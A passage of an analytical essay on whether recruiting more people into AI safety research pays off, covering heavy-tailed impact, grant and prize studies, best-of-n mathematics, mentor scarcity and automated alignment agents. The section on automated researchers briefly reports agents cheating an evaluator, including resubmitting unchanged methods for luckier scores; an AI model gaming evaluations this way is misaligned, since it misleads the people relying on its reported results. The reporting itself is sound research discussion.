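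Downloads were more unequal in the worlds where people could see the download counts, and the songs that succeeded varied between worlds. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a given world.

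The experiment shows that cumulative advantage can create inequality and make it hard to predict who will benefit, but it can't show how strong the effect is in science, where readers have more reason to check a paper's quality.

Citations share some properties with downloads. 80,000 Hours points out that they could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, because attention tends to go to whoever is already ahead. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, built a model of this kind to challenge the Q model. He and Vwani Roychowdhury had earlier traced identical misprints through reference lists and concluded that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. In the new model, all scientists are equally talented, and they copy citations at random but are more likely to copy one if its author already has many citations.

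Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each over the equivalent of ten years. In one typical run, a single scientist wrote three of the 25 most cited papers. If every paper were equally likely to be highly cited, the probability of any scientist having three would be 0.2%, but it happened in more than half of the simulations. The simulated careers also looked much like the real ones in Sinatra's data, including the apparent differences in Q.

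The match is only qualitative, and Simkin had to make 10% of citations self-citations to correct a lopsided distribution. He also doesn't claim that citing is entirely random. Only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics (27%) appear on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists, but the share among mathematicians generally is just 0.93%. His model does show that a stable Q doesn't prove ability, because a reputation that builds on itself can produce the same pattern.

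### Grants and prizes

Researchers can study the effect of early success by comparing people who were almost equally promising before one of them succeeded. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants for the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who have recently finished a PhD. The funder ranks applicants by evaluation score and funds everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly identical scores, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the grant.

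| Outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the Veni itself. There was no such gap between applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list.

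Part of the difference arose because fewer of the narrow losers applied for a mid-career grant. Among those who did apply, about 44% of the narrow winners and 25% of the narrow losers succeeded, although the people who chose to apply are not a random sample of either group.

Bol and colleagues found that, for applicants near the funding cutoff, winning the grant led to more money and better jobs but no visible increase in later publications, citations or h-index.

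A much larger replication found a smaller effect on funding. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) announced it in *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science funding holds true*. The study covered 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of people who won early funding later won more from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the overall gap therefore reflected differences between applicants that existed before the first decision, and the gap near the cutoff could be due to chance.

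The replication did find that winners were more likely to apply again. It estimated that an average applicant had a 36% chance of reapplying within five years after a success, compared with 29% after a rejection. Reviewers did not seem to favour earlier winners. Many of the programmes had no strict cut-off score, so comparing applicants just above and below the line is less reliable than in the Dutch study. Still, the comparison suggests that the Dutch result is at the high end.

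Prizes allow a more direct test of Merton's claim about credit. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang studied biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment that also brings generous funding. They compared citations to papers the scientists had published before the appointment with citations to matched papers by similar scientists. The appointment could not have improved a paper already in print, so any extra citations must have come from the author's new status.

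The gain in citations was small and brief. It was larger for papers whose quality was harder to judge and for scientists who had been less well known. Reputation seems to matter most when readers have little other evidence of quality, as may often happen in a young field.

If cumulative advantage explains who ends up at the top, recruiting more people adds less than it appears to. A university system with 50 chairs still has 50 after the number of applicants doubles. A new entrant who wins a chair adds only the difference between their work and the work of the person who would otherwise have held it. Merton made a similar point about the French Academy, which has 40 seats and has therefore always left out people as distinguished as its members. AI safety is growing, so its number of senior posts is less fixed, but experienced mentors and well-known research groups are still scarce.

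The grant studies also suggest an alternative to recruiting. Some able people give up after narrowly missing out on a grant, so Bol and colleagues propose that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. A fellowship could do the same at almost no cost.

### Talent and luck in a simulation

People who think success is mostly luck often cite *Talent versus Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018), which simulated 1,000 people over 40 years, each starting with ten units of capital. Talent followed a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Lucky and unlucky events moved around at random. An unlucky event halved the capital of anyone it reached, while a lucky one doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

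Capital became extremely unequal even though talent was not. In one run, the richest person had a talent of 0.61, barely above average, and ended with 2,560 units of capital. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit.

This result follows largely from the simulation's rules. Doubling and halving would create a heavy tail even if everyone had the same talent, and talent only helps people exploit good luck. A person with a talent of 0.8 who meets ten lucky events can expect eight doublings, compared with six for a person with a talent of 0.6. Two extra unlucky events would cancel that advantage. Talent would matter more if it varied more or also protected people from bad luck. The simulation shows that a very successful person need not be very talented, but none of its rules come from measurements of real careers, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens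 in research.

### Telling the causes apart

Some researchers try to infer the cause of this inequality from the shape of the distribution. Joo and colleagues link each family of distributions to a different process. Zhukov and colleagues treat a power law as a sign of runaway cumulative advantage, and a lognormal as a sign that skill has had a fair chance to accumulate. American research grant totals are lognormal, which they take as evidence of relatively fair competition.

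The shape of a distribution isn't enough to show whether ability or luck produced it. Shockley's fixed abilities produce a lognormal, but so would a long series of random multipliers among people of equal ability. In another of Zhukov's datasets, German fighter pilots who scored their first victory in 1940 fit a power law best. Zhukov's team attributes this to the better training of pilots who had served before the war. If that's right, differences in skill can also produce a power law.

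The persistence of Q over a career is better evidence for personal differences. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q estimated from the first half of the career agreed with Q from the second half, within the expected error. Luck that affects each paper independently can't produce lasting differences between people. Simkin found a mistake in how Sinatra's team calculated the predictions of the luck-only model. Correcting it shrinks the gap between the two models a good deal, but the model with personal differences still fits better.

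It is much harder to say whether the lasting differences come from ability or accumulated advantage. The studies of grants and prizes suggest that one early success has little effect on citations, which favours the ability explanation. But they measure the effect of a single event among people who were already doing well. They would miss advantages that build up over decades, or that began with a place at a good university, and no experiment has randomly assigned such advantages.

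The answer matters a lot to recruiters. If all the variation in Q and in the number of papers is personal, a physicist at the 99th percentile gets about seven times as many citations over a career as the median physicist. A field that recruits the median physicist instead loses about six median careers' worth of citations. If half of the variance comes from advantages that would have gone to someone else, the ratio falls to four and the loss to three median careers.

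No comparable estimates exist for AI safety, and its researchers have short publication records. In most MATS cohorts, the median fellow has published one or two papers since applying. If the physicists' variances applied to these fellows, an estimate of log Q based on two papers, each with ten years of citations, would have a correlation of only 0.56 with the true value.

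## How much more people improve the best result

Whether researchers differ through ability, luck or accumulated advantage, a field that recruits more of them gets more work in total, and its best single contribution may be better. Woods and Ace hoped for both, but the total amount of work and the value of the best contribution grow at very different rates. The calculations below assume that newcomers' impact comes from the same distribution as everyone else's, which may be too generous.

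### The total

Expected total impact is the number of people multiplied by their average impact. A field with ten times as many people therefore has ten times the expected total, whether impact follows a bell curve, a lognormal or a power law. The only exception is a power law with α of 1 or less, which has no finite average, and none of the research data come close to that.

Heavy tails make total impact less predictable, because more of it rests on a few people. At σ = 1.5, the total impact of 100 people has a standard deviation equal to 29% of its expected value, compared with 5% at σ = 0.5. With 1,000 people at σ = 1.5, this falls to 9%. A small programme can therefore do much better or worse than expected by chance.

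Whether the total or the best result matters more depends on the work. If ten groups each find a different security flaw in an AI system, their contributions add up. But if they each develop a method for detecting deception and everyone then adopts the best one, the other nine methods add little.

### The best of n people

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) gives a rule that holds for almost any distribution. If n people are drawn at random, the fraction of the distribution above the best of them is about 1/n, with some random variation. The best of 100 people is therefore near the level that one person in 100 exceeds, and the best of 1,000 is near the level that one in 1,000 exceeds. The field's gain from the extra 900 people depends on the gap between those two levels.

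On a bell curve they are close together. There is no exact formula for the expected best of n draws, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a good approximation, in standard deviations above the average:

expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If a trait is normally distributed, the highest value is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in a group of 100 people and 3.2 in a group of 1,000. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 1,000 men is on average only about 5 cm taller than the tallest of 100.

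In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of impact follows a bell curve, so moving up the curve multiplies impact instead of adding to it. Going from 100 to 1,000 people moves the typical best person up by 0.73 standard deviations. At σ = 1.5, that multiplies the best person's impact by e^(1.5 × 0.73), or about three, from about 40 times the median to about 120 times. The expected total grows tenfold, so the best person's share of it falls from about 13% to about 4%.

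For a power law, the level that one person in n exceeds is the x for which (m/x)^α = 1/n, which gives

typical best ∝ n^(1/α)

Increasing the number of people tenfold therefore multiplies the typical best result by 10^(1/α). The table shows this gain for two such increases.

| Distribution of impact | Top 1% share | From 100 to 1,000 people | From 1,000 to 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.87 | 7% | × 1.9 | × 1.7 |
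| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 20% | × 3.0 | × 2.5 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | × 4.6 | × 4.6 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 66% | × 8.1 | × 8.1 |

The best result grows almost in proportion to the number of people only when α is close to 1. Under a power law, having ten times as many people multiplies the best result by ten times the square root of the top 1%'s share of impact. The most unequal research figures so far were for citations to *Nature* papers. The top 1% had 26% of those citations, which would imply a 5.1-fold increase in the best result. For a ninefold increase, the top 1% would need to hold 81% of all impact.

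In a 2023 online discussion about speeding up alignment research, one commenter reported simulating how the expected maximum of a heavy-tailed sample depends on its size and finding a roughly linear relationship. The commenter gave neither the distribution nor the sample sizes. The result is correct for α just above 1, but not for the distributions that fit research data. It could also come from simulating only a narrow range of sample sizes. With α = 1.5, the expected best results from 500, 750 and 1,000 people lie almost on a straight line, but the line does not pass through zero, and doubling from 500 to 1,000 people raises the expected best result by only 59%.

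A doubling is also more realistic for AI safety than a tenfold increase. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the field. If that number doubled, the field's expected total impact would double too, while the typical best result would rise by about a third under the lognormal with σ = 1.5.

### The chance of an exceptional newcomer

Jones's rule implies that in a field of n people, one more person has about a 1 in n chance of surpassing everyone already there, whatever the distribution. In a field of 1,000, the next recruit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming its best researcher. If the field doubles, its best researcher is equally likely to be a newcomer or an existing member.

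A new recruit is unlikely to become the best researcher, but the heavier the tail, the larger the improvement when one does. A newcomer who surpasses the typical best of 1,000 people does so by 64% on average under the lognormal with σ = 1.5, and by 200% under a power law with α = 1.5.

Someone might care less about how good the best researcher is than about having at least one above a certain standard. In the running example, one researcher in 930 has more than 100 times the median impact. A group of 100 has a 10% chance of including such a person and a group of 200 has a 19% chance, so doubling a small group nearly doubles its chances. A group of 1,000 already has a 66% chance, and doubling it raises that to 88%. This is the strongest argument for broad recruitment based on the heavy tail, but it holds only if the people a field needs are rare enough that it may not have one yet. If they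 are too rare, the chance stays tiny even when the field doubles. Going from 1,100 researchers to 2,200 raises the chance of having someone with more than 1,000 times the median impact from 0.2% to 0.4%.

### Research as repeated draws

Economists use the same mathematics to explain technological progress. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) offers an explanation for why patenting had stayed roughly constant for forty years while research employment had risen sharply. In its model, researchers draw new production techniques at random from a distribution, and the economy uses only the best technique found so far for each good. As that technique improves, new draws are less likely to beat it.

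*Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on the model, gives the rate at which an industry makes improvements when the draws come from a power law:

improvements per year = n × λ × (X/A)^α

Here n is the number of researchers, λ is the number of discoveries each makes in a year, X is the lowest productivity a discovery can have, and A is the productivity of the current technique. With α = 1.5, doubling A reduces the share of discoveries that improve on the technique to 35% of what it was. The average size of an improvement doesn't depend on A.

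A field of constant size therefore improves its best result more and more slowly. Suppose its researchers make 1,000 draws a year and α is 1.5. After the first year, they need nine more years to make the typical best result 4.6 times better, and another 90 years to do so again. To keep improving at a steady rate, the field has to keep growing. Jones shows that the growth rate of the best result equals the growth rate of the total number of draws divided by α, so if the total grows by 3% a year, the best result improves by 2% a year.

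This model is pessimistic because it assumes that researchers learn nothing from earlier draws. In practice, they learn where to look. The teaching note represents this by letting X rise in step with A, so even the worst new discoveries get better as A rises. A constant number of researchers then makes improvements at a constant rate. An extra researcher can also contribute more than their own draws, since what they learn may improve everyone else's.

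Jones considers another way people can add more than one draw each. New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Ten techniques that can each be used or left out give 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles the number. If researchers can evaluate combinations quickly enough, the best result can keep growing exponentially even when the quality of ideas has a thin tail, like a bell curve's. He argues that the evidence favours this model over Kortum's, which predicts a constant flow of valuable ideas, because patents and academic papers have become substantially more numerous.

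Jones's model also allows for duplication, which he calls "stepping on toes". The number of new ideas that researchers evaluate depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ (not the λ in the formula above). At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces only 68% more ideas. Both models describe whole economies, so we can infer little from their estimates about a field of a thousand people. But they do show that the case for recruiting depends on whether newcomers would make fresh attempts, repeat old ones or improve everybody's attempts.

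### Whether more people shorten the wait

A better result is of little use to AI safety if it arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time.

Soares observed that newcomers with the vision and drive to lead research usually pursue their own direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early alignment researchers, and thought that John Wentworth's arrival had not really sped up either of them. He guessed that research partners and support staff could make a research leader about twice as fast. He had tried and failed several times to get research leaders to work in the same direction. He didn't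 think anyone was doing anything wrong, since new fields often grow this way, but he worried about how long it would take.

He gave a deliberately crude model in which every visionary's approach succeeds, but only after 30 years of study. The first success then comes 30 years after the first visionary started, no matter how many others join.

One reply was that a fixed duration is a strange assumption, and that an exponential distribution is more natural. Under this distribution, an unfinished project has the same chance of succeeding in any given month, however long it has been running. With n independent projects, the chance that at least one succeeds in a short period is n times as high, so the average wait for the first success is 30/n years. With ten projects, the average wait would be three years, the same as if ten people had split the work of one project perfectly.

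This assumption is as extreme as Soares's. With 1,000 approaches, the first success would take 11 days on average, which is hardly enough time to read the relevant papers. The exponential distribution makes a new project as likely to succeed on its first day as on any later one.

Computer scientists have worked out the case in between. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied programs that find a correct answer after a random length of time. One way to speed up such a program is to run n copies and stop when the first one finishes. If each run needs a minimum time x₀ followed by an exponentially distributed time with an average of 1/λ, then

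average wait = x₀ + 1/(nλ)

Extra copies shorten only the second part, so the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1 + 1/(x₀λ) as n grows. The table applies the formula to research approaches that each take 30 years on average.

| Independent approaches | Exactly 30 years each | At least 10 years, then 20 more on average | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 15 years | 7.5 years |
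| 10 | 30 years | 12 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 10.2 years | 0.3 years |

With a ten-year minimum, the first ten approaches save 18 years, and another 90 save less than two. Truchet and colleagues tested their prediction method on three standard search problems. It predicted the actual speed-ups very well with up to 100 processors, and to within about 20% with up to 256.

The disagreement with Soares is therefore mainly about how long the quickest possible success would take. The commenter who ran the simulation also accepted that Soares's point holds if every attempt needs a minimum amount of time. This minimum matters even more for people who join late. If an approach needs at least ten years, somebody who starts in 2026 cannot finish before 2036, whereas under the exponential model a late starter is as likely as anyone else to succeed next month.

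Soares's model also leaves out the possibility of failure. Other participants in the discussion thought it more realistic that most approaches lead nowhere and nobody can tell which until someone tries them. Suppose each approach takes exactly 30 years and has a 5% chance of working. Ten independent approaches then have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and 30 approaches have a 79% chance. More people make a success at the end of the 30 years much more likely, though they don't make it come sooner.

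That calculation only holds if the approaches fail for different reasons, and researchers who have read the same papers may well share the same mistaken assumption. Soares worried about people each going their own way, but that tendency helps here because their attempts are more independent than those of people who join an existing programme. He also suspected that some workable approaches only become visible after earlier ones have failed. If so, some of the work has to wait for those failures, however many people are in the first generation.

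### Automated attempts

AI systems can now make some research attempts, so a field can multiply its attempts without recruiting anyone. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten known failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

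For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator then tested the method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. It disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

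Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for the same benchmarks. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers received $150.

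Unlike the agents, the researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources. The agents' score for each failure is also the best of about 150, and some methods score well through luck. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, the best score would have been about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement noise above its true value. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that an agent resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score.

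The agents could have won just by making more attempts. The researchers submitted about four ideas per failure, compared with the agents' 150. If all of these had come from the same distribution, an agent would have had the best idea 97% of the time, and the agents would have had a more than 80% chance of winning all seven comparisons. The result is good evidence that agents can make many useful attempts cheaply, but not that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's.

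The 150 attempts were also not independent. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique from the existing literature, and across the ten failures the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while scores rose. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods, results on a separate behavioural audit were much better for one failure and worse for another. The agents did seem to stack in Soares's sense. In a test on sycophancy, they closed 23% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17% when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run.

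Chen and colleagues compared 30 agent runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 that didn't, and the two groups performed about equally well. On problems like these, a newcomer who mainly contributes one more idea to try may add very little.

The agents could make so many attempts because each test took about half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only after a model has been working for days, and that testing a fix will therefore require long runs. Adding parallel agents doesn't shorten this minimum duration, so a test that takes five days can't be finished in 48 hours.

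Much alignment research has no reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and another 2% fail but look like successes. A thousand attempts would then yield about ten real solutions and 20 false ones, and the ratio would be the same for 10,000 attempts. The field would gain more from people who can tell the two apart than from further attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour even for problems with benchmarks, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

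## Who joins when recruitment widens, and what they cost

The gains from extra people depend on two assumptions that critics of broad recruitment doubt: that newcomers resemble the researchers already in the field, and that they don't make anyone else's work worse.

### People who need persuading

Ngo thinks later recruits are weaker, and he doubts the judgement of people who need a softened message or social proof (signs that respected people already take the subject seriously). One commenter agreed, saying that the later arrivals they most respected had needed no outreach. Another thought the best people would find the field anyway, and that good research attracts them better than advertising does.

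The claim is plausible because the earliest entrants were strongly selected. Ngo dates the field's turn towards professional careers and growth to about 2014 or 2015. Anyone who joined before then had to take an unfashionable idea seriously when it offered little money or status. But such selection also excludes good researchers who prefer conventional careers. One reply to Ngo pointed out that a skilled mathematician or machine-learning researcher might be well suited to interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) without being drawn to unconventional causes.

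Ngo is an exception to his own rule. He needed a lot of social proof before he joined, and says his thinking improved through contact with world-class people and from seeing the OpenAI board crisis up close. He doubts that many others could repeat this.

Another person who replied had run about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023, and had a fair idea of what at least half of them understood. Only two had a sound grasp of the core ideas in alignment. Poor teaching may explain this more than lack of ability, since the same person complained that introductory courses leave out some of those ideas. The host still favoured explaining the problem widely, partly because this can take few resources.

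Outreach might find most of the exceptional people even if Ngo is right that it attracts weaker people on average. Suppose 1% of those who arrive unprompted are exceptional, compared with 0.2% of those who need persuading. If 100 people arrive unprompted and outreach attracts 1,000 more, outreach brings in two of the three exceptional people. The field would have to sort through 500 people for each exceptional recruit it gains from outreach, so the case for outreach depends on how much time and money the sorting takes.

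Some participants also doubted that joining early is a sign of good judgement. One counted about a dozen people who attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. They probably got the idea from one another, since people who had each worked out the importance of AI risk alone would be unlikely to cluster in one college. This suggests that equally able students at the other colleges missed the idea because they had different friends.

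### Able people who never meet a field

Kidd makes the same point more generally in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He doesn't think growth has to lower the average quality of research, because most smart people are outside the field and, until recently, academics had trouble recognising AI safety as a research subject.

Some of the best evidence on how much talent a field can miss comes from research on inventors. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked American patent records to tax returns and identified 1.2 million people who had applied for or received a patent. They also linked 16.4 million people born between 1980 and 1984 to their parents. About two in 1,000 of these people had become inventors by their early thirties. Among children of the richest 1% of parents, the rate was eight in 1,000, ten times the rate for children from families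 with below-median incomes.

Bell and colleagues used the school math scores of about 430,000 children in New York City, 452 of whom became inventors, to estimate how much of this gap reflected ability. Scores at about age eight predicted patenting well, but they accounted for less than a third of the gap between children from richer and poorer families. By eighth grade, when children are about 13, scores accounted for half of it, perhaps because poorer children had fallen behind at school.

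*Nature Versus Nurture*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an estimate that differences in ability at birth explain only 5.7% of the gap. That figure is far more precise than the evidence supports. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Bell and colleagues do not try to divide the gap between nature and nurture, and warn that test scores are an imperfect measure of the ability to invent.

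They have stronger evidence that children's surroundings matter. Among people living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis were especially likely to patent in medical devices, which many companies there make. A child whose parents held a patent in amplifiers was much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas, a difference that genes can hardly explain. Girls were more likely to grow up to patent in a technology if women in their area did so, but the number of male inventors made no difference.

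Bell and colleagues also compared children who moved to more inventive areas at different ages. They estimate that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%. This assumes that families who move when their children are young don't differ in other relevant ways from those who move later.

Women, minorities and people from poorer families who became inventors received about as many citations to their patents as other inventors, and they were just as under-represented among highly cited inventors as among inventors generally. If they had needed more ability than others to get in, their patents should have been cited more than average. The result fits the idea that many people in these groups stayed out because they never met an inventor, and that those who stayed out included as large a share of exceptional people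 as those who got in. Bell and colleagues call these exceptional people "lost Einsteins", and estimate that America would have four times as many inventors if everyone invented at the rate of white men from the richest fifth of families.

This is good evidence against assuming that people who haven't yet joined a field must be less able. It supports widening the pool of applicants more than admitting a larger share of them, because the missing inventors had not tried and failed to meet a standard. The exposure studied was also growing up among inventors, which probably has much more influence than watching a video about AI risk as an adult. Someone who already knows about AI safety and has chosen other work isn't a lost Einstein. Bell and colleagues add that the people who never became inventors may be doing something else of great value to society, and any gain from recruiting them would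 have to exceed that value.

### The time of mentors

New recruits need people to train them. Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, fellow applications by 1.8, and deployed research talent by 1.25. After three years at those rates, mentor applications would have grown about 11-fold and fellow applications about sixfold, but deployed research talent would only have about doubled.

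He discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 25% growth a year, it would become six times larger. Tenfold growth would require 33% a year, and hundredfold growth would require 78%, which is almost the rate at which fellow applications are rising.

AI safety has too few people whom other researchers trust to supervise well, though evidently enough who volunteer to mentor. MATS accepted everyone who volunteered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of volunteers for its winter 2026 programme.

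MATS reached a similar conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Most interviewees worked on technical safety, and a smaller number worked on governance. Each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before quality fell, so organisations with money to hire still held back. They looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute almost at once. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

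The interviewees considered having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because professors tend to praise all their students. The people a field has overlooked are the least likely to have worked with anyone whose opinion its employers trust, so when employers hire this way, outreach doesn't help much until someone has supervised the new people for a while.

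Interviewees suggested that mentors should write structured evaluations of every fellow, and that four-week trials could let organisations assess four to five times as many candidates, though the trials would produce less research. Some found that AI tools had made juniors less useful. Experienced engineers noticed when an AI agent had designed a program badly, whereas juniors often accepted its work and left code that somebody had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

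MATS describes all this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in the finding that fellowships are crucial to hiring.

In the running example, a researcher at the 99th percentile has 33 times the median impact. If that researcher spends 5% of a year supervising one newcomer, the field would lose about 1.7 years of work by a median researcher. A newcomer of median ability who stays in the field makes up for that in less than two years. If only one newcomer in five stays, that one has to make up for the supervision of all five, which is more than eight years of median work. With the physicists' σ of 0.87, the loss is less than 0.4 of a year per newcomer.

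Newcomers also need time to learn before they can teach the next arrivals. If nobody leaves, a field that grows 25% a year has 20% of its members in their first year, and one that grows 80% a year has 44%. A commenter on Kidd's essay worried that very fast growth would stop members from passing on what they know, and that people surrounded by weaker peers would develop more slowly even before they applied to a selective programme.

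### Applicants who learn to pass

Kidd answered the worry about dilution by saying that selective programmes can enforce high standards later. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, replied that a larger crowd makes those standards harder to enforce. People who feel the field owes them a place will work at looking like good candidates, and some may try to change how the field judges people. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

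He also compared applications to what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. Buyers will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls. Selectors who cannot trust impressive applications will likewise discount all of them, including the honest ones.

Kidd said he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants, though he added that he might be naive or that the pressure might come later. MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years, and the share of applicants it accepted had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Habryka answered that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if his argument were right. He is right that the rate can't settle the matter, because it also falls when a programme attracts many weak applicants. The two also disagree about whether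 the quality of MATS participants has declined.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them are strong, and 80% of the strong applicants and 10% of the weak ones pass a test.

| Situation | Strong applicants who pass | Weak applicants who pass | Share of passers who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 applicants | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Outreach adds 1,000 weak applicants | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Weak applicants also learn to pass 20% of the time | 80 | 380 | 17% |
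| The same, after a second test that works equally well | 64 | 76 | 46% |

The second test restores the original proportion, as Kidd would expect, but it also rejects another 16 strong applicants, and somebody has to assess 460 people. It works this well only if the coaching that helps people pass the first test doesn't also help them pass the second. Months of work with a mentor are probably much harder to fake than a form or a timed exercise, but the field is short of mentors' time.

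In 2023 MATS described how it discouraged people who were not serious about safety. It paid much less than its typical participant could earn in an industry internship, and its application required people to engage seriously with hard questions about AI safety. Such hurdles keep out people who mainly want money or a line on their CV, but low pay may also keep out able people who cannot afford to accept it, including the kind of people Bell and colleagues found missing among inventors.

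### Attention in a large field

A newcomer's good idea has to reach other researchers before it can help the field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest that this gets harder as a field grows. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it in a year.

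Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, overloaded readers and reviewers interpret new papers by how they relate to famous ones, so authors stay close to famous work and unusual ideas lose out. Second, new ideas compete with each other, which Chu and Evans compare to sand falling on a pile. If grains drop one at a time, one can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if sand falls quickly, many small avalanches interfere with one another and none spreads far.

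Citation patterns fit this account. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers is also more stable in larger fields. Its correlation from one year to the next is 0.25 in fields that publish 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that publish 100,000.

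Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the older work it drew on. The last column below is their estimated share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers a year | Papers with positive disruption | Papers in the most disruptive 5% overall | Implied number of highly disruptive papers |
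|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are disruptive falls sharply, but their number still rises. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. On these figures, larger fields produce at least as many new ideas in total, but each additional paper adds much less.

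The cause is uncertain because fields tend to grow as they age, and an older field may have a settled canon for reasons other than size. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule this out directly. With controls for calendar year and lasting differences between subjects, they found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Comparing fields by size alone implies an increase of nearly 0.25, so the controls remove well over half of the apparent effect of size.

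They also found that individual authors cite famous papers slightly more often as their field grows. This makes it less likely that the whole change comes from new generations with different habits.

For AI safety, the effect is probably modest at first. With the estimate of 0.09, doubling a field's output would raise the correlation by less than 0.03. The study covered broad subjects such as artificial intelligence, so its findings may not apply to a small field where most researchers know each other's work.

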